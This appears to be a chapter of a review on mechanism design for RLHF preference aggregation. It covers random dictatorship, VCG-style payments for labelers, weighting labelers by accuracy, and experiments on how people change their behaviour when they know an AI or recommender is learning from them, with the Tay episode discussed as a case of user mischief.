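The disadvantage is that the votes do not show how much is at stake. Suppose Ines likes jokes exactly as much as Karl dislikes them, and both care slightly about accuracy. In half of its queries, the chatbot chooses between an accurate answer with a joke and an inaccurate one without. In the other half, the joke is in the inaccurate answer. Since their feelings about jokes cancel out, the best policy for the two of them is to pick the accurate answer every time. But Ines always votes for the joke and Karl always votes against it, so random dictatorship picks the accurate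 answer only half the time, no better than a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from random dictatorship is unbounded. Whatever chance the lottery gives each person, there are preferences for which it delivers an arbitrarily small share of the possible gain. The share can fall below 1/k because they measure gains relative to a coin toss, so one person's losses can cancel out another's gains. They have in mind a small group with a very strong preference that a large majority weakly opposes. Suppose one student in ten values information about Pell Grants at 1, and the other nine each value avoiding it at 0.1. Including the information is best for the ten as a group, but a majority vote would never include it, and random dictatorship would include it only 10% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

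### The loss on real data

To estimate the size of the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to real people's choices in four datasets. The largest group they describe is 2,387 annotators who compared language models' answers in the Community Alignment dataset. The other datasets concern which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

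The margin in the table is the average gap between the majority and minority shares of the vote, so a margin of 60 points means an 80–20 split. The next column shows what random dictatorship would lose if every query had the same amount at stake and the majority always favoured the option with the higher total value.

| Dataset | Average margin (points) | Loss if all queries mattered equally | Loss found |
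|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 34% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 | 40% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 48% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 | 59% | 41.8% |

The losses are smaller than you would expect from the margins alone, which means people agreed more about the queries with the most at stake. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features count in an option's favour but disagreed on how much those features count. Annotators in the other two datasets often also disagreed on whether a feature counts for or against an option, but their strong preferences did not cancel out as Ines's and Karl's did.

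These figures depend on how well the fitted weights capture what people want. The weights correctly predicted about 88% of the kidney choices held back for testing, but only 60% of the Moral Machine choices, where guessing would get 50%. The 41.8% is therefore the least reliable of the four losses. The figures are also averages, and some annotators in the Community Alignment data ended up worse off than under a coin toss, though this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest social welfare.

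A loss of 26% is large, but far below the 99.96% that a 1/k bound would allow for a group of 2,387. A developer who expects people to misreport might reasonably accept it, especially since the policy with the highest welfare depends on reports of how strongly people hold their preferences, which they have reason to exaggerate.

### Charging for influence

Payments let a system take account of how strongly people feel and still make honesty their best strategy. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. The system picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

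The robot in the earlier example can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the values are in dollars, so that Ines values a paperclip at $0.60 and a staple at $0.40, and Karl values them the other way round. If the robot served only Karl, it would make 90 staples, worth $54 to him. Ines pays the difference between $54 and what the robot's output is worth to him when she takes part.

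| Ines claims | Robot makes | Worth to Ines | Worth to Karl | Ines pays | Ines nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

Exaggerating still gets her the paperclips, but she now pays for Karl's loss and ends up 10 worse off. She would have netted the same 36 by staying out and letting the robot make staples.

The scheme works because Ines's net result is her own value plus Karl's reported value, minus 54, and she can't change the 54. She therefore wants the robot to maximise the sum of her true value and Karl's reported value, which it does if she tells the truth. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that people may have any preferences over the outcomes, whereas here the outcome includes a bill and everyone prefers to pay less.

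Karl also pays 4, so the two of them pay 8 for a result worth 100. The money has to go to someone else, because if the system returned it according to what they had claimed, they could have a reason to lie again.

### Payments in RLHF

Sun and colleagues adapt the scheme to a company that trains one language model for several groups. They include the penalty for moving away from the original model when they calculate how much worse off each group makes the others. They prove that every group then does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

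In the earlier example with three answers, a group could raise its expected value from 0.600 to 0.626 by reporting 0 for the answer it liked least. With these payments, the same lie raises the amount the group owes from about 0.053 to 0.083, which more than cancels the gain.

The company has little freedom to choose other prices. Sun and colleagues show that, for common training penalties, any payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company's estimate of each answer's value to a group is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. But the scheme works only when the objective is a sum, so it can't be used with a method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the worst-off group.

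The main practical drawback is the extra computation. To measure how much a group's presence hurts the others, the company has to know which model it would have trained without that group, so serving ten groups takes ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions saved during training, which needs no extra runs but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to some groups. In their simulations with Llama-2 7B, honest reporting gave the best net result in every case they report, though they tried only two ways of lying.

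*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to individual labelers. Each labeler divides 100% between the answers instead of picking one. One rule in the paper takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to add up to 100%. Suppose one labeler favors the first answer by 60 to 40 and all the others favor the second by 80 to 20. The lowest shares are 20 and 40, so the group's result is 33 to 67. If the lone labeler claims about 87 to 13, the lowest shares become 20 and 13, and the result is 60 to 40, which matches that labeler's true preference no matter how many others disagree.

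Park and colleagues design a charge, again modelled on VCG, under which each labeler does best by reporting their shares honestly. They acknowledge that RLHF developers mostly don't impose such charges, but suggest that a government agency regulating large models could collect them through taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays each labeler.

### Objections to payments

Payments measure preferences in money, which gives richer people more influence. Suppose Ines has the same preferences as before, but is so much richer than Karl that a dollar matters a tenth as much to her. Her honest values in dollars are now 540 for 90 paperclips and 500 for 50 of each, while Karl's are still 36 and 50. The robot makes 90 paperclips, because their total value is 576, compared with 550 for 50 of each. Ines pays 18 dollars, which she barely notices, and gets the result she previously had to lie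 to get. The low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants would have the opposite problem, since they could offer little money for something that matters a lot to them.

VCG payments also fail when people coordinate. Suppose Mara shares Ines's tastes and a fourth colleague, Jonas, shares Karl's. If all four are honest, the robot makes 50 of each item and nobody pays anything. If Ines and Mara instead both claim that a paperclip is worth 1 and a staple nothing, the average claimed value of a paperclip rises to 0.7 and the robot makes 90 paperclips. Without Ines, the average would still be 0.6, which is enough for 90 paperclips, so her participation appears to make the others no worse off. The same is true of Mara, so each gains 4 and pays nothing, while Karl and Jonas lose 14 each. One person with two accounts could do the same.

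Payments also raise the question of whether people should have to pay for a say over a system's values. Someone who changes the result pays for it, while someone who agrees with the majority usually pays nothing. That may be acceptable to hospitals already sharing the cost of a model, the sort of case Sun and colleagues have in mind, but for a public chatbot it would be like charging a fee for casting a decisive vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

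### Changing how much each labeler counts

A system can also reward honesty with influence instead of money. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) considers labelers who give feedback over many rounds. Developers normally give everyone's feedback equal weight. Hao and Duan instead adjust the weights during training to give more influence to labelers with more accurate feedback. The system doesn't know at the start which labeler is most accurate and has to learn this as it goes. A labeler who lies now risks having less influence later.

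In their model, labelers want to influence the system's estimate of people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the final AI model does, and that these two goals can differ, as when Karl claimed to love rhyme to get answers about his football club.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a related method to filter out careless users. They show users answers from two models, one stronger than the other, and discard the labels of users who don't pick the stronger model's answer often enough to seem attentive. A strategic user could pass this test by labeling honestly most of the time and lying only about the topics that matter to them.

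Both methods need a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on the labeler's own preferences. That is reasonable for tasks such as summarising a paragraph, where the result can be wrong. When people disagree about values, a labeler with an unusual but sincere view may look inaccurate. Giving that person's reports less weight would encourage labelers to report what they expect others to say.

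## What people do when they know a system is learning from them

Several experiments since 2023 show that people change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from them. But hardly any of this evidence comes from the situation that Fickinger and colleagues analysed in 2020, where people with conflicting preferences compete to influence one system. Much of what participants did was closer to teaching than to misreporting.

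### Teaching an AI to share

The ultimatum game is a standard test of how much people care about fairness. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had online participants play 24 rounds in which they accepted or rejected an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, while a control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3. The two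 groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate.

Rejecting unfair offers could have been an investment in a larger bonus later. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and were promised 15% in the later session. If every offer amount was equally common, rejecting all the unfair offers cost about 5 cents on average. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could add 45 cents to the later bonus.

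A second experiment tested this explanation. One group of 127 people trained an AI for themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would face, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls did, and their rejection rates did not differ significantly. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports five experiments with the same general result. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes similar results in a version where nobody in the study would ever face the AI.

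*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reversed the roles by having participants train an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make later. A selfish person who expects to make those later offers should accept every offer during training, because that earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later, but participants still rejected unfair offers.

| What participants expected of the AI | Best choice for someone who wants only money | What participants did |
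|---|---|---|
| It will make offers to them | Reject unfair offers, if this teaches it to offer more | Rejected more unfair offers than controls |
| It will make offers to others | Accept everything | Rejected more unfair offers than controls |
| Nobody will meet it | Accept everything | Rejected more unfair offers than controls |
| It will respond to their own offers | Accept everything | Rejected unfair offers |

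Self-interest explains only the first row. A wish to teach the AI to be fair fits the second and fourth rows better, though it is less clear why anyone would teach an AI that nobody will encounter.

Participants may also have wanted to please the experimenter. In every round of the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI. This may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for, or just made people feel watched. In the 2024 paper, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though the researchers had told them their choices no longer trained anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit, but a wish to appear consistent would produce the same behavior.

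The researchers did not ask participants why they behaved as they did. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool warns that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that people may have expected others to return the favour, and that they might find fairness less appealing if it cost them more than a few cents.

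*Opting In?* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that people were just responding to a cue. Participants could choose whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read how the training would work. Most agreed to the training but skipped the explanation, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. If the mere mention of AI training were enough to cue this behavior, those who skipped the explanation should have rejected more unfair offers too. But participants chose whether to read it, so the readers may have been more conscientious or more concerned about fairness to begin with.

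An AI trained on these choices would overestimate how often people reject low offers when no AI is learning from them. The participants' behavior is hard to call misreporting, because they may have been showing the AI what they sincerely think it should do. They also didn't need to exaggerate to cancel out anyone else's influence, because nobody in these experiments had a reason to teach the AI to make unfair offers.

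### Steering a music player

People have a more direct reason to steer a recommender system, because they receive its recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a custom music player to test whether people do so. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

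After a five-minute warm-up, participants listened for another five minutes. Before this second session, some were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest were told neither. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so participants' earlier clicks had no effect on what they heard.

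People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than people who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time.

People may click a button more simply because they were told it matters, which could explain the second result. But Cen and colleagues point out that the listening-time group gave fewer likes and dislikes than people with no information, although the group's instructions mentioned neither. They add that people who expected recommendations used controls such as pause and rewind more, though no instructions mentioned these, and that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what was being compared.

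These arguments are convincing for the effect of expecting recommendations, but less so for the effect of knowing what the algorithm tracks. If people used that knowledge to steer their recommendations, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant sign of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people relied on their experience with real music services, but a wish to help the researchers could produce the same pattern.

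One comparison does point to self-interest. People who used music recommendation services more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among everyone else. Frequent users presumably cared more about getting good recommendations.

Extra likes are not misreports, though, since someone who rates more songs may just be giving the algorithm a fuller account of their tastes. The survey after the experiment produced clearer examples of false signals. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Ines did much the same when she made one paperclip and one staple despite slightly preferring staples. The signal is false if taken literally, but it leads the system closer to what the person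 wants.

About 47% of the survey answers described deliberate steering on real platforms, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These shares are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied widely. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to report it.

People who try to steer a recommendation algorithm may not succeed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who spend longer on tempting content than on content they value more. If the algorithm maximises the time they spend, they have to turn down tempting items now to get better recommendations later. Only users who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the others end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective.

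### Campaigns to change other people's feeds

Many recommender systems also use one person's behaviour to predict what similar people will like, so users can influence one another's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. The paper also cites organised campaigns, including one in which TikTok's book communities interacted more with content by marginalised authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing it.

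These campaigns are the closest documented match to the multi-principal problem. Many people share one system, and some send it signals that differ from their own tastes in order to change what it does for everyone. But the campaigns' stated aim is fairer treatment for others, so their participants are more like the people who taught an AI to share than like Ines at the thermostat.

Fedorova and colleagues show how such a campaign can help. A system with limited data may learn what the majority likes and miss the tastes of a minority. If some members of the majority overstate their interest in a niche item, the system can learn to recommend it to the people who really want it. The exaggeration has to be large enough for the system to detect, but not so large that the system classifies the campaigners as part of the minority.

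They also trained a book recommender on data from the website Goodreads, after altering the data to simulate a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their records. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. False signals can therefore raise social welfare, as they did when Ines and Karl both made pins. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the simulation does not measure what the TikTok campaigns achieved.

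Researchers do not seem to have documented a comparable campaign aimed at the labels used to train a language model.

### Was Tay a case of misreporting?

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launching it in 2016. Fickinger and colleagues blame conflicting aims as well as inputs that users could manipulate. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person. Users wanted entertainment, though only some wanted Tay to be offensive.

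Fickinger and colleagues read the pranksters' racist messages as exaggeration, like an extreme demonstration that pulls a compromise toward what one person wants. This reading holds only if the pranksters wanted Tay to be less offensive than their own messages, just as Ines asked for 26 degrees because she wanted 22 and would have been unhappy with 26. Neither Fickinger and colleagues nor Treiman and colleagues, who also discuss Tay, give evidence that the pranksters wanted a milder Tay. Their messages may have been sincere, if they wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible, or sabotage, if they wanted to embarrass Microsoft.

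Mischief is the simpler explanation for what happened to Tay. The case shows that a public learning system can attract people who will deliberately corrupt it when doing so has no consequences for them. It is weak evidence about how people behave when they depend on a system and disagree about what it should do.

### Bad labels without strategy

Labels can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to steer the system. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a preference, or construct one on the spot. They studied PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points.

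Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

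They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given identical answers clearly different scores. They attributed 25 to a lack of real preference and 14 to preferences people had constructed on the spot. Another four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These inconsistencies skew the combined results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of whether the prompt is harmful.

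That does not prove that the filtered judgments are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The scale could also explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies are not just carelessness, because they remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content.

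A developer who finds strange labels should therefore not assume that someone is gaming the system. But the study does not rule out strategic labeling, because none of its categories covers it. A strategic labeler who follows one false reward function throughout, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, may look unusually reliable. A filter that removes inconsistent labels would keep that person's labels and drop those of honest but undecided people, which would give the strategic labeler more influence.

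### Who would want to steer a language model?

No published study appears to have measured strategic labeling in the training of a deployed model. Theory shows that labelers who care how the model behaves can sometimes gain from misreporting, but paid labelers may not care much. They are typically crowd workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and they get paid whether or not they like the finished model. Each is also one of many and seldom knows how the developer will combine the labels.

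Labelers may also lose work if they give false labels. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI hired labelers for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and stated openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Labelers in this position have good reason to work out what the researchers want, which may differ from their own preferences.

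Instructions can change labels substantially. In an experiment on a simple grid task, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared people who had learned a particular way of judging behaviour with people who had not. Reward functions fitted to the trained group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Paid labels may therefore reflect the training that developers give labelers as much as the labelers' own preferences.

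ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presumes that OpenAI uses these choices to train later reward models. These users have more reason than most paid labelers to steer the system, because they will keep using it, and some care a great deal about how it handles politics, religion or their own profession. Organisations that supply a whole reward model, as in Sun and colleagues' example of hospitals sharing a model, have still more at stake and more influence over the result. A developer could look for coordinated patterns in such data, but because it would see only people's choices, it would still need some independent evidence of what they really prefer.
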